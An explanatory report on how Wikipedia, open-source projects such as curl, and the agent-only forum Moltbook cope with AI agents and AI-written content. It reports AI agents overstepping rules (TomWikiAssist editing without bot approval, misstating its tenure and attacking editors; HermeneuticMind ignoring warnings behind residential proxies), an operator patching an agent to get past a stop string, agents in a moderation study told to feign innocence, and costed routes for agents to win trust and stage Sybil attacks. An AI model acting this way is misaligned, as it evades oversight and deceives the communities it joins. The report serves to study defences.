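Anyone who wants to run a bot must get approval first. Older bots were easy to recognise because they made the same kind of edit very quickly on many pages. An AI agent can work at a person's pace on varied subjects, so its editing pattern may not reveal that it is automated.

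Volunteer patrollers review every newly created article. They read the text and can look up its sources, so they can catch errors even when the account has 500 earlier edits. Looking up sources is the slow part, but Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (January 2026) shows why patrollers can't safely skip it. Wiki Education trains students and others to edit, and brings in about 19% of English Wikipedia's new active editors. It ran 3,078 new articles by its participants through the AI detector Pangram, which flagged 178. About half of the staff then spent a month checking the flagged articles.

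Only 7% of the articles Pangram flagged cited sources that didn't exist. But more than two-thirds failed verification, meaning they cited a real and relevant source that didn't contain the claim. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed verification. Most of the edits the staff reverted had looked acceptable at first. Wiki Education gives no failure rate for the articles Pangram didn't flag, so it's unclear how much worse the flagged ones were than ordinary student work.

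### TomWikiAssist

In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing articles on AI safety and long-term forecasting, according to *TomWikiAssist* in The Wikipedian, a newsletter about Wikipedia. The account belonged to an AI agent built with Anthropic's model Claude and OpenClaw, software that lets a model act autonomously. The agent also created several articles, including "Long Bets", which The Wikipedian judged competent enough to pass a casual review but not an expert's.

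Patrollers recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. If the newsletter's dates are right, the agent had been editing for only days, though it later wrote that it had been editing for weeks. When questioned, it said it was an AI agent and added a notice to its user page. According to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026), it had not applied for bot approval and later said this was because the process was slow.

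An editor then posted a string of characters designed to trigger Claude's safety features and stop it from responding. The account stopped posting. Ilyas Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby, blocked the account for running an unapproved bot.

Blocked accounts can usually still write on their own talk pages. Less than a week later, Lebleu asked on the agent's talk page what the bot had been for. The agent answered at length and named its supposed operator. When another editor tried the string again, it failed, and the agent posted a complaint accusing that editor of incivility and harassment. The agent then lost access to its talk page too. The accused editor searched the agent's public code and found evidence that the operator had changed it between the two attempts. Such a string can evidently stop an unprepared agent, but the operator can respond by changing the code.

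The agent's operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial modelling company Covexent. He said "there was a bunch of important stuff missing from wikipedia" and he thought the agent could do a decent job of adding it, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026). By the agent's account, Jacobs told it to edit Wikipedia, but it chose the articles and made the changes without his approval. Jacobs called the ban an overreaction and objected to the stop string and to editors' efforts to find out who ran the agent.

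The agent also published blog posts that criticised the editors, although it called the block itself "fair". Jacobs said he "might have suggested" that it write about the experience, so the posts are weak evidence of what such an agent would do unprompted.

### Agents that don't admit it

According to ForkLog, Lebleu thought the editors were very lucky that the bot operated openly, because others have an interest in hiding what they are. Its openness probably helped editors block it more than it helped them find it, since patrollers had already flagged its writing when it admitted to being an agent. After that, editors could apply the bot rule without having to prove anything. If it had denied being a bot, they would have had to work out whether it was an agent or a person pasting in a chatbot's text.

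On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It had been adding AI-generated text to a range of articles, ignoring warnings and using residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from household internet connections. The account stopped editing, and an administrator blocked it. If it was an agent, editors can catch an undisclosed one. The Wikipedian did not describe either case as sophisticated or hard to catch.

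These cases can't show what share of agents the editors catch because, unlike in the r/changemyview experiment, nobody has a list of the automated accounts to check against. New-page patrol also covers only new articles, so it misses an agent that adds occasional sentences to old ones. One editor guessed that anyone in the discussion about agents could create one that edited Wikipedia undetected, and neither case contradicts that.

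Some people had reasons to hide on Wikipedia before AI agents existed. *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026) recounts a *New York Times* report that Jeffrey Epstein's hired image managers created networks of fake accounts to sneak changes past administrators. A client like that would not want an agent whose identity is disclosed on its user page.

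### Rules on AI-written text

Wikipedia's editors had started tightening the rules before TomWikiAssist appeared. In August 2025 they let administrators delete certain AI-generated articles without the usual review period. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes the reasoning that a site where people can generate bogus content quickly needs to be able to delete it just as quickly. The rule covers pages with signs that nobody reviewed them, such as a chatbot's message to its user left in the text or references that don't exist. Only 7% of Wiki Education's flagged articles had invented sources, so checking for nonexistent references would have caught few of them.

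Under the guideline that followed on 24 November 2025, language models "should not be used to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025). TomWikiAssist's new articles broke this rule as well as the one on bots.

The guideline of 20 March 2026 goes further and prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite any article content. It has two exceptions:

- **Copyediting:** editors may ask a model to suggest changes to their own writing and use some of them after checking, as long as the model adds no content of its own.
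- **Translation:** editors may use a model to translate articles from other language editions. They must know the other language well enough to confirm that the translation is right, and they must check the original article's sources, according to heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

Wikipedia soon narrowed the copyediting exception in its guideline on writing articles with large language models. On 22 March, the guideline allowed models to suggest "refinements", but by 27 March the version in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) allowed only "basic copyedits".

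Support for the guideline was overwhelming, though reports of the count differ. Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy* gives 40 to 2, while an editor commenting in *The Signpost*, Wikipedia's own newspaper, gave 45 to 2. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that Lebleu, who proposed the guideline, argued an agent can run 24 hours a day and do far more damage than a person, even one using a language model. David Lovett, a veteran editor, told Adair that the rule wasn't strict enough.

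Others doubt that editors can enforce any ban. In a paper that Bayer (2026) reviewed in *Proposed tagging system for AI involvement; successful and unsuccessful AI tools*, Ahamed, Wang and Matthews argued that AI use is already common and difficult to detect, and proposed that editors label how they had used it. Bayer noted that their source for the difficulty of detection dated from 2020, before current models and detectors. An editor replied that Wikipedia also bans undisclosed paid editing, which it can't entirely stop either.

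The editor's reply is persuasive because a rule can deter well-meaning people and give editors grounds to remove whatever they do find. Labels have the same weakness as Reddit's bot labels. Ahamed and colleagues observe that editors often have reasons to hide their use of tools, such as avoiding blame for the tools' errors.

A small trial that Bayer also covered offers some support for the copyediting exception. Thirty-six audiology students in Brazil edited Wikipedia with or without ChatGPT, and experts rated 30 of the texts without knowing which had involved ChatGPT. Language scores rose by 0.68 points with ChatGPT and 0.28 without it, but scores for content and references showed no significant difference.

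The guideline protects people who write like a language model by requiring more evidence than style for sanctions. It advises editors to consider whether the text follows the core content policies and what else the person has recently edited. An undisclosed agent is therefore harder to sanction if its sources are sound, but if they aren't, editors have a reason to act without proving who wrote the text.

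### Measuring AI text in articles

Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) made an early estimate in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, using articles created in August 2024. They set two detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars, to flag 1% of articles written before GPT-3.5, which they assumed were human-written. At that setting, the detectors flagged over 5% of the new English articles. The flagged articles were typically of lower quality and often promoted their subject or took sides.

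The share flagged isn't the share written by AI. Let f be the share flagged, a the false-positive rate and s the share of AI-written articles that the detector catches. If π is the true share of AI-written articles, then f = πs + (1 − π)a, which gives:

π = (f − a) / (s − a)

With f at 5% and a at 1%, the answer depends heavily on s:

| AI-written articles the detector catches | Implied share of new articles written by AI |
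|---|---|
| 100% | 4% |
| 75% | 5% |
| 50% | 8% |
| 25% | 17% |

*TSM-Bench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) tested four ready-made detectors of AI-written text. All four were more than 93% accurate on articles that GPT-4o wrote when simply asked for a Wikipedia article. Accuracy fell to between 47% and 73%, where guessing would score 50%, when the model did tasks that editors use it for, such as writing a paragraph from retrieved sources, summarising an article or making a biased passage neutral.

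In a further test across six models, Binoculars scored 58% on English opening paragraphs and 52% when a model continued a person's paragraph. Detectors that Quaremba and colleagues trained on these tasks did much better, at about 80% to 92%, except on single sentences. Text that a model writes from sources is harder for patrollers to spot because it shows fewer signs of AI writing than text written from a bare request.

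Pangram, which Quaremba and colleagues didn't test, may do better. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), it correctly classified 200 human texts, 50 of them from Wikipedia, and 200 AI-written ones. Researchers working with Wiki Education also ran it on student edits from 2015 up to ChatGPT's release, and it classified all of them as human. These results are good evidence that Pangram rarely mistakes ordinary human-written Wikipedia prose for AI writing, although it had trouble with outlines and bibliographies. The same can't be assumed of other detectors, since one in *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) wrongly flagged 17% of 2,000 human-written Wikipedia texts.

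Pangram flagged 5.8% of Wiki Education's new articles since 2022. This is close to the figure from Brooks and colleagues, but it covers a particular group of newcomers and includes articles from before ChatGPT. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (Huang et al., 2026) estimates that language models had an effect of about 1% on articles in certain categories, but this measures their influence on the articles, not the share of new articles that a model wrote.

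The newest figures come from Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (July 2026). The share of its students' text that Pangram flagged peaked in spring 2025 and has since fallen to just above 10%. This share includes drafts and exercises, which produce most of the flags. The fall followed new training and automatic emails to anyone whose text Pangram flagged. In autumn 2025, 5% of participants triggered an alert on a live article, compared with the 25% Wiki Education had expected from the earlier trend.

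There was no comparison group, and students who get an email about flagged text may learn to disguise it. Wiki Education acknowledges that it can't tell how much AI text Pangram misses.

When text is flagged, staff remove it from the live article and ask the student to quote the source passage that supports each claim. The text may return if the student can do this, so the process depends less on the detector being right. A reviewer can find a quoted passage much faster than they can search the whole source for support, which moves most of the work from the reviewer to the contributor. An AI agent could supply quotations too, but if they are real and support the claims, the text has passed the test that most of the flagged articles failed.

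### The volunteers' workload

Editors who suspect AI writing can tag the page with a warning banner, which also adds the page to a clean-up list. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, collected all 11,882 of these tags from October 2024 to September 2026. Editors added an average of about 190 a month before December 2025 and more than 900 a month afterwards. The rise could be due to more AI text or to more editors looking for it. Morgenstern and colleagues didn't test whether the tags were correct.

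In the reasons they gave, editors often objected to enthusiasm, promotional language and exaggerated claims of importance. Students in Vermont, asked what makes writing seem AI-generated, more often mentioned neutrality and lack of opinion. Morgenstern and colleagues conclude that people tend to notice writing that doesn't suit its setting. On Wikipedia, that would favour an agent that writes dry, encyclopedic prose.

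*Signs of AI writing*, the list of warning signs kept by Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup, is public, unlike Stack Overflow's. An operator can give a model the list and tell it to avoid everything there, but honest editors can also see what might make others suspicious and dispute it. The list warns that not all text with these features comes from a model.

The reasons given for tags have become much less informative. Between December 2025 and September 2026, the share that named a feature of the text fell from roughly 80% to under 20%. Many now consist only of a link to the noticeboard where editors coordinate the clean-up. This saves the tagger time, but anyone who wants to check or contest the tag has to find the evidence elsewhere.

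There is less evidence about backlogs. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a description of editors "being overwhelmed" by reports about language models in the months before the March guideline, but gives no count of unreviewed pages. The tags give a rough idea of the workload. There are more than 900 a month, about five times the 178 articles that occupied half of Wiki Education's staff for a month. Volunteers can save time by deleting a bad article instead of checking every claim, but this also removes whatever was correct.

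Three of the 797 editors who placed tags accounted for 70% of the total, but the work had begun to spread to more editors by the end of the period. Between June and September 2026, the most active editor's share fell from 53% to 25%, and the number of editors placing tags each month rose from 128 to 163.

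## Open-source projects: admission by vouching

On Wikipedia, volunteers check edits after they appear. In open-source software projects, which publish their code for anyone to use and improve, a maintainer reads an outsider's proposed change, called a pull request, before merging it into the code. Outsiders can also report security flaws. Both practices depend on outsiders not sending more than maintainers can read. Public contributions on GitHub, where most of this work happens, doubled to 2.5 billion in 2026, according to Google Open Source Blog's *This Week in Open Source for December 4, 2026* (2026). Some projects have responded by accepting code only from people whom a member vouches for.

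### curl's bug bounty

curl is a program and software library for transferring data over the internet, with billions of installations. For years it paid a bounty to anyone who found a security vulnerability. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that a team of seven was getting three or four reports a week, only a small fraction of them valid.

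Many of the AI-written reports that arrived in 2025 were completely made up. In his slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg describes one in which the faulty function, the crash and the debugging session were all invented. According to the Linux news site LWN, he tried several remedies. A form asking reporters whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports, after which people stopped admitting it. People he banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little.

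In January 2026, cURL received seven reports within 16 hours, none of which described a vulnerability, according to Rudra (2026) in *cURL Gets Rid of Its Bug Bounty Program Over AI Slop Overrun*. The project ended the bounty on 1 February and left HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports. It returned to HackerOne in March, without the bounty. By then the made-up reports had almost stopped, but the total number of reports kept growing.

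| Date | Reports to curl | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 3–4 a week | A small fraction valid |
| January 2026 | 7 in 16 hours | No vulnerabilities |
| April 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% confirmed as vulnerabilities |
| Late October 2026 | About 10 a day | 13 confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting publication |
| 5 November 2026 | 45 in one email | 11% confirmed, 80% ordinary bugs |

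The April figures come from Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Better models probably explain much of the change, since accurate reports increased even though they no longer earned a bounty. Ending the bounty may also have discouraged invented reports, but the two causes can't be separated because they came within weeks of each other.

The last row covers a batch of reports that curl requested from a scanning service run by Anthropic. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) judged the reports high quality but said they far too often labeled bugs as vulnerabilities. All but four of the 45 identified a problem.

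Accurate reports take longer to handle than nonsense, and Stenberg estimates that each one takes hours to days. If a report took three hours, each of the seven team members would spend an hour and a half a week on reports at the 2025 rate, and 30 hours a week at ten reports a day. In his slides, Stenberg also quotes the security company Contrast Security on an AI scan that cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

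curl can't solve this by refusing to hear from strangers. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg says that every one of the hundreds of recent reports involved AI, and that ignoring real flaws because an AI found them would leave users vulnerable. Instead, the project spread the work. Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) announced that from 26 October, people should report all but the most serious flaws in public, where anyone can help assess them. Attackers can read these reports too. Stenberg saw no way to avoid that, so the project keeps reports of the most serious flaws private.

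Pull requests are different, because a project loses only an improvement when it turns one away. After a steep rise in AI-aided pull requests, curl limited each contributor to two open at a time, whether or not they use AI, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* (2026). This limit works only if contributors can't open extra accounts, since an operator with 50 accounts could still have 100 pull requests open.

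### How Vouch works

Mitchell Hashimoto, who develops the terminal program Ghostty, released a stricter system in February 2026. He argued that AI had "eliminated the natural barrier to entry" that used to let projects trust people by default. Understanding a codebase well enough to change it once took so much effort that few unqualified people tried.

*Vouch* (mitchellh, 2026) gives each account one of three states: vouched, denounced or unknown. The project lists vouched and denounced people in a text file, one per line, with a minus sign before each denounced name. In the standard GitHub setup, only collaborators with permission to change the project's code can vouch. They do so by replying "vouch" to a person's comment or post, and the software adds that person's name to the file.

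When someone opens a pull request, the software looks up their name and can close the request automatically if nobody has vouched for them. Each project decides what else to restrict, and can choose instead to admit unknown people and block only those it has denounced. A collaborator denounces someone by posting a comment, which may include a reason such as "Submitted AI slop".

People who have been vouched for normally can't vouch for others, so deceiving a maintainer once admits only one account. In the system Douceur analysed, by contrast, a few accepted accounts could admit any number more. In a later release, also announced by mitchellh, a project can name additional people who may vouch, which spreads the work but gives an attacker more people to deceive. Unlike a personhood credential, Vouch doesn't check that each account belongs to a different person, so one person could persuade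 two maintainers to vouch for them under two names.

Projects can also share their lists, so that a person trusted in one is automatically trusted in another. This saves honest contributors from starting again in each project, but it also spreads mistakes. Suppose each of 20 projects has a 2% chance of wrongly vouching for a particular fake account, and their mistakes are independent. A project that accepts anyone on any of the 20 lists has a 33% chance of admitting the fake. Requiring a person to be on two lists would cut this to 6%, but honest newcomers would then need two vouches as well. If projects also share denunciations, one maintainer's bad judgment could wrongly shut a person out of many projects.

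It's hard to tell how many projects enforce Vouch. The documentation calls it experimental and names only Ghostty as a user. Vouch had 3,024 GitHub stars by April 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Vouch*, but stars show interest rather than use.

### The newcomer objection

Regular contributors all start as strangers to a project, and a stranger who could fix a small error in five minutes may not bother if they first have to introduce themselves and wait for an answer. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), a study of projects' contribution rules, warns that limits and prior approval may increase friction for legitimate contributors. It leaves measuring the effect to future research, so the number of useful contributors such rules turn away is unknown.

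Supporters of vouching reply that it takes less effort than it seems to. A newcomer can describe the change they want to make in a paragraph, which a maintainer can read much faster than a thousand lines of code. It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* points out that shared lists save contributors from repeating this for every project.

Projects also restricted contributions in harsher ways, which are worse for newcomers than a rule that explains how to get in. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) found that the most common countermeasure in projects' AI policies was to close suspect pull requests, at 48.4%. The database project rqlite warns that it may do so "without comment", and PocketBase temporarily accepted pull requests only from existing collaborators.

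Dana Fine, whose article the Google Open Source Blog summarises, prefers to screen contributions automatically. Her team uses software that returns pull requests to contributors until they meet the project's rules, which cut the queue from 300 pull requests to 30. This keeps the project open to strangers and saves maintainers a lot of reading. But an AI agent can keep correcting and resubmitting a rejected pull request until it passes, so these checks may hold back a careless person for longer than a well-built agent.

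### Why a score needs a starting point

In a *Show HN* post, a developer called rosslazer presented Vouchbook, which collects Vouch files from across GitHub and combines them into one score per person. Vouches from projects with many stars count for more. He planned to let projects use the score to approve contributors automatically.

That would bring back the kind of general score that vouching was meant to replace, and there is a mathematical reason to distrust it. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proved that no symmetric reputation function can resist Sybil attacks. A function is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of links between accounts, not on the accounts' names.

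This is because an attacker can copy the pattern of vouches. Suppose the most trusted member of a 1,000-person community has vouches from 300 others. An attacker creates 1,000 accounts and has them vouch for one another in the same arrangement. The attacker's top account has the same position in the copy as the real top member has in the original, so any symmetric function must give both the same score. Giving more weight to vouches from well-regarded members doesn't help, because the attacker has copied those members too. A symmetric function can prevent the attacker from gaining by this only if it gives everybody the same score, which makes the scores useless.

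Vouchbook's stars don't obviously solve the problem, since any GitHub account can give one. An attacker could copy the stars along with the vouches.

The copy fails if the calculation starts from a member the community already trusts. Suppose each vouch has a strength between 0 and 1, and an account's score is the product of the strengths along the best path from the trusted member. If the attacker's best account scores 0.5, no new account the attacker creates can score higher. Every path to a new account passes through a vouch that an honest member gave the attacker, and multiplying by further strengths can't raise the score. Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which scoring functions based on paths or flows from a chosen member are Sybil-proof.

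However, the attacker could create 10,000 accounts that each score 0.5. If 0.5 is enough to vote, the attacker has 10,000 votes. A community that counts votes therefore also needs to limit how many false accounts it admits.

### Advogato's limited supply of trust

Raph Levien built such a limit into Advogato, a message board for free-software developers that opened in November 1999. Members certified one another as Apprentice, Journeyer or Master, and the software used these certificates to determine who could post. Levien's *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics* (2004) describes the calculation as a flow through a network.

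Trust flows from a few hand-picked "seed" accounts along the certificates. Each account has a capacity that limits how much trust it can receive, and accounts further from the seeds have smaller capacities. An accepted account keeps one unit of trust and can pass the rest to the people it has certified. In Levien's example, an account with a capacity of 9 can pass on up to 8 units. The software finds the way of distributing trust that delivers a unit to as many accounts as possible, and accepts those accounts.

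An attacker's accounts can certify each other freely, but this creates no new units. If the attacker deceives four honest members who each have a capacity of 3, at most eight units can reach the attacker's accounts, however many accounts the attacker creates. The method limits how many hostile accounts get in, but it doesn't keep out any particular one.

The site gathered over 1,000 active members, and Levien reports very little spam or trolling, which he calls "strong anecdotal evidence" that the method works. But he was judging his own site, and a small board for programmers may not have attracted a determined attacker.

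In *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant*, Jesse Ruderman described a hole in the security proof. The proof limits the attacker by the capacities that deceived members have after the attack, but an attack can raise those capacities. An attacker deceives one member close to the seeds and many distant members, who are presumably easier targets. The attacker then gets the first member to certify the distant ones, which brings them closer to the seeds and increases their capacity. The number of false accounts can then grow with the square of the attacker's effort. Matt Brubeck objected in a comment that an attacker might persuade members to certify only the attacker's own accounts. Ruderman answered that one of those accounts could then certify the distant members, with no more than four times the effort, and Brubeck conceded.

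### SybilLimit's bound

*SybilLimit* (2008), by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, proved a bound for a network with no central list or seeds. Each member's own software decides whom to accept, starting from that member. The paper calls a link between an honest member and a false account an "attack edge". An attacker can create any number of false accounts, but gets an attack edge only by winning a real person's trust.

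The software follows links at random from account to account. It relies on the assumption that honest members are so well connected that a short random walk could end almost anywhere among them, a property called fast mixing. Walks from false accounts can reach honest members only across attack edges. The protocol makes walks that cross the same link in the same direction follow the same route from then on, so a thousand false accounts behind one attack edge share a few routes. A member accepts another account only if their routes meet and the account has registered there, and each route has room for only a few registrations.

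With n honest members, the number of false accounts accepted per attack edge is on the order of log n. For a million members, log₂ n is about 20, so 50 attack edges would admit roughly 1,000 false accounts. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because the proof leaves out a constant factor. In a simulation with a million members, Yu and colleagues found about 10 false accounts per edge, or 500 for 50 edges. By either estimate, false accounts would make up at most about 0.1% of the network.

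The same attack does far more damage to a small community:

| Honest members | Attack edges | Rough number of false accounts | False accounts per 100 honest members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 660 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 500 | 50 |

Most open-source projects are closer to the bottom row than the top. Gatekeeper, a later protocol, does better when there are few attack edges. It limits admissions to the order of log k per attack edge, where k is the number of attack edges (Tran, Li and colleagues, *Brief Announcement*). With 50 attack edges, that is about 5.6 admissions per edge, or 280 across all 50, regardless of community size.

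Vouch only reads lists and runs neither protocol, so these bounds don't protect the projects that use it. For the bounds to apply, the network of vouches would also have to mix quickly. Yu and colleagues found that walks of 10 to 20 steps were enough in two real social networks and a database of computer science coauthors. Vouches may cluster more tightly around individual projects. If they do, the protocols would reject honest people whose project has few links to the rest.

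### What a link costs now

All of these bounds depend on the number of attack edges, but none limits how many an attacker can get. They assume that attack edges are hard to get because each one takes a real person's trust. Yu and colleagues assumed strong relationships from ordinary life, and said their method needs much stronger trust than a record of past dealings provides. A maintainer who vouches for someone after a few polite messages about code is relying on that kind of record.

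An AI agent could make false accounts much cheaper, as some illustrative figures show. Suppose one in twenty long, helpful exchanges with a maintainer ends in a vouch. If a person spends ten hours on each exchange at $20 an hour, a vouch costs $4,000 and 50 of them cost $200,000. Spread over 1,000 false accounts, that is $200 per account. If an agent does the same work for $5 of computing per exchange, the cost falls to $5 per account. That is still about nine times what sellers charge for a four-year-old Reddit account, but a marketer could afford it.

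People could win this kind of trust dishonestly before agents existed. In 2024, an engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. An account called Jia Tan had planted it after more than two years of useful contributions, which had earned it a role as co-maintainer. Such attacks were rare partly because they took so much patience, but an agent can wait for two years on many projects at once.

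curl's experience in 2026 shows that work done largely with AI can earn a maintainer's trust. Engineers at the security company Aisle pointed their AI tools at curl for about a year. They found 35 vulnerabilities that curl went on to publish, more than any other group or person had, and wrote several dozen accepted changes to the code. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, says curl has a closer relationship with Aisle than with any other security organisation. But he also credits the "team of skilled humans" behind the findings, and Aisle acted under its own name, with a business to lose if it cheated. The case shows that useful AI work opens doors, not that an agent posing as a person could have got as far.

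Ordinary contributors' conversations were much less convincing. In October 2026 Stenberg complained that many people pasted long AI-written explanations instead of talking to the maintainers, and he suspected that some didn't understand the changes they had sent. Asking a contributor a direct question may therefore still expose careless AI use, but it's a weaker test of an operator who has told the model to answer briefly and to the point.

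An attacker may be able to use an identity people already trust instead of earning trust. The Google Open Source Blog reported in December 2026 that a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension had appeared under the genuine publisher's identity on Open-VSX, a public registry of programming tools. SybilLimit's model treats a hijacked account as a false one, so all its links to honest members become attack edges. In a network of a million members, taking over one maintainer's account with 50 links would let in roughly 1,000 false accounts, the same number as 50 separate deceptions would.

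## Moltbook and agent registries: reputation where the members are AI agents

Moltbook, a forum that opened in late January 2026, is meant only for AI agents, whereas Reddit, Wikipedia and open-source projects have to tell software from people. Moltbook's homepage invites people to watch. The site copies Reddit's design, with agents posting in topic communities, commenting, voting and following one another. A post's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, and an agent's karma is the total approval it has received for everything it has written, according to *MoltNet* (2026).

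*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) analyses 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 27 January to 9 March. It describes how agents take part through OpenClaw, the software behind TomWikiAssist. The owner installs a Moltbook file, which tells the agent to download a checklist from Moltbook's server at regular intervals (every 30 minutes from 5 February) and carry it out. Each time, the agent reads the feed, may comment or post, and then goes back to its other work.

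### Karma with few votes behind it

Agents commented far more than they voted. The 6.7 million comments received 1,084 downvotes in total, and 97.3% of them received no upvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues think this is because the checklist didn't include voting. A separate file recommended upvoting good posts, but agents mostly ignored it. Around 1 March, Moltbook added an explicit voting instruction to the checklist. The share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, but the share of posts with one fell from 62.5% to 60.9%. The data cover only four days after the change, so they support this explanation only weakly.

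The top five accounts held 551,000 karma points, about a sixth of the total, while the median agent had 1 and the average agent 29. The top account had 235,000 karma but only four posts. No post on the site received more than 7,858 upvotes, so those four posts could have earned it at most about 31,000. Comments or deleted posts might explain some of the rest, but Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the top accounts didn't earn their karma by taking part.

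Karma was also a poor guide to the quality of an agent's comments. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) used a language model to rate three comments from each of the 5,000 most active commenters. The correlation between these ratings and karma was 0.02, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The low-rated agents were mostly lazy or self-promoting rather than malicious. However, comments received only about a fifth of all upvotes in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, so some agents may have earned their karma with good posts, which the model did not rate.

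*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between karma and followers, and treats this as evidence that agents trust others with a good record. Zerhoudi and colleagues put the same correlation at 0.001. A few extreme accounts can greatly change such a figure, which may explain the conflict. Even the higher figure wouldn't show that karma tracks quality, since agents may follow whoever appears most often in their feeds.

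### Who was really posting

Moltbook's homepage listed more than 2.8 million agents, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). Zerhoudi and colleagues found only about 121,000 that had posted or commented. Their data include most of the 1.5 million posts listed on the homepage, so the great majority of registered agents had probably never posted.

Some of the "agents" may have been people. Registering takes a single request to the server, with no login. Zerhoudi and colleagues say a person then confirms the agent by email and a post on X, while *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* describes linking an agent to a human as optional. Neither registration nor confirmation proves that software wrote a post, because a person could send text through the same interface or tell an agent exactly what to write.

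Gal Nagli documented vulnerabilities in the site's infrastructure, and agents published passwords and access keys in their posts. If any of those keys were for Moltbook, anyone who copied them could have posted as the agent. Some accounts look more like simple scripts than language models. The most active one still posting near the end of the study made 58,995 posts and comments, typically 0.012 seconds apart.

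Few agents stayed active for long. Of those with at least five posts or comments, 92.7% had gone silent at least two days before the data ended. Two days is a short silence, but many of these agents probably didn't meet Resnick and colleagues' condition that accounts last long enough to have a future worth protecting.

From 8 February, Moltbook used a common defence against new accounts, limiting agents to 3 posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours. Average first-day activity fell from 33 actions to 4, and nearly all of the drop was in comments. The average number of posts stayed above three, so Moltbook may not have enforced the post limit consistently.

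On 25 February, Moltbook began requiring agents to solve a maths puzzle before a post became public, to check that they were AI rather than human. Over the following week, daily posts rose from about 12,000 to 32,000, and the share flagged as spam rose from 8% to 16%. The puzzle didn't prevent these increases, but it may not have caused them, because Moltbook relaxed its rules on following at the same time.

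### Questioning a suspect agent

An agent can write harmless posts while following hidden instructions to promote a product. *Moderation by Interrogation* (Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Bot-Mod, a system that tries to find such aims by asking an agent up to three questions. One asks how the agent decided where to post, and another asks for links and threads that the moderator can check. The last confidently accuses the agent of serving a goal outside the discussion and asks it to correct any mistake.

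Bot-Mod considers five possible aims: honest participation, covert promotion, pushing a political or ideological line, coaxing out secrets such as passwords, and spam. A language model acting as moderator first gives each aim a probability based on the post alone. After each answer, it takes on the role of an agent with each aim in turn and calculates how likely it would have been to give that answer. The probability P of aim t then changes to:

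P′(t) ∝ P(t) × exp(15.4 × [ℓ(t) − μ(t)])

Here ℓ(t) is the average log-probability of each word or word fragment in the answer if the agent has aim t, and μ(t) is the typical value for answers to that kind of question. The ∝ means the system rescales the results to add up to 1. If an answer fits covert promotion better than honest participation by 0.1 on this scale, the odds of promotion relative to honest participation rise by a factor of e^1.54, or about 4.7. Bot-Mod flags the agent if the combined probability of the four malicious aims reaches 50%.

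In tests on communities it had been tuned on, the system detected 67% of malicious agents and wrongly flagged 9% of honest ones. In other communities, it detected 58% and wrongly flagged 7%. Its overall score, which also rewards identifying the correct aim and has a maximum of 1, was 0.736 in the communities it had been tuned on and 0.684 in the others. When the system judged from the post alone, those scores were 0.610 and 0.604.

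Al-Lawati and colleagues then told the malicious agents to act innocent if a moderator questioned them. Bot-Mod caught slightly more of them than before, apparently because their sudden claims of innocence didn't sound like honest agents' answers. But a model that simply read the answers and gave a verdict caught 11 to 13 percentage points fewer than before.

About 45% of the agents in these tests were malicious. If only 5% were, roughly seven in ten of Bot-Mod's flags would fall on honest agents. Al-Lawati and colleagues also used invented personas instead of real Moltbook members, basing them on behaviour seen on the site and running them on three small language models. One of these models was also the moderator, which may have made its answers easier to predict. A stronger model might be better at keeping up a cover story.

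### ERC-8004: ratings that anyone can add

ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries where AI agents can look up one another's reputations, for example before paying another agent to analyse data. The registries run on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that nobody can quietly alter. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base up to 13 May 2026. Together they held about 173,000 registered agents, but only 3% to 15% of the agents on each chain had a valid registration file listing a service they offered.

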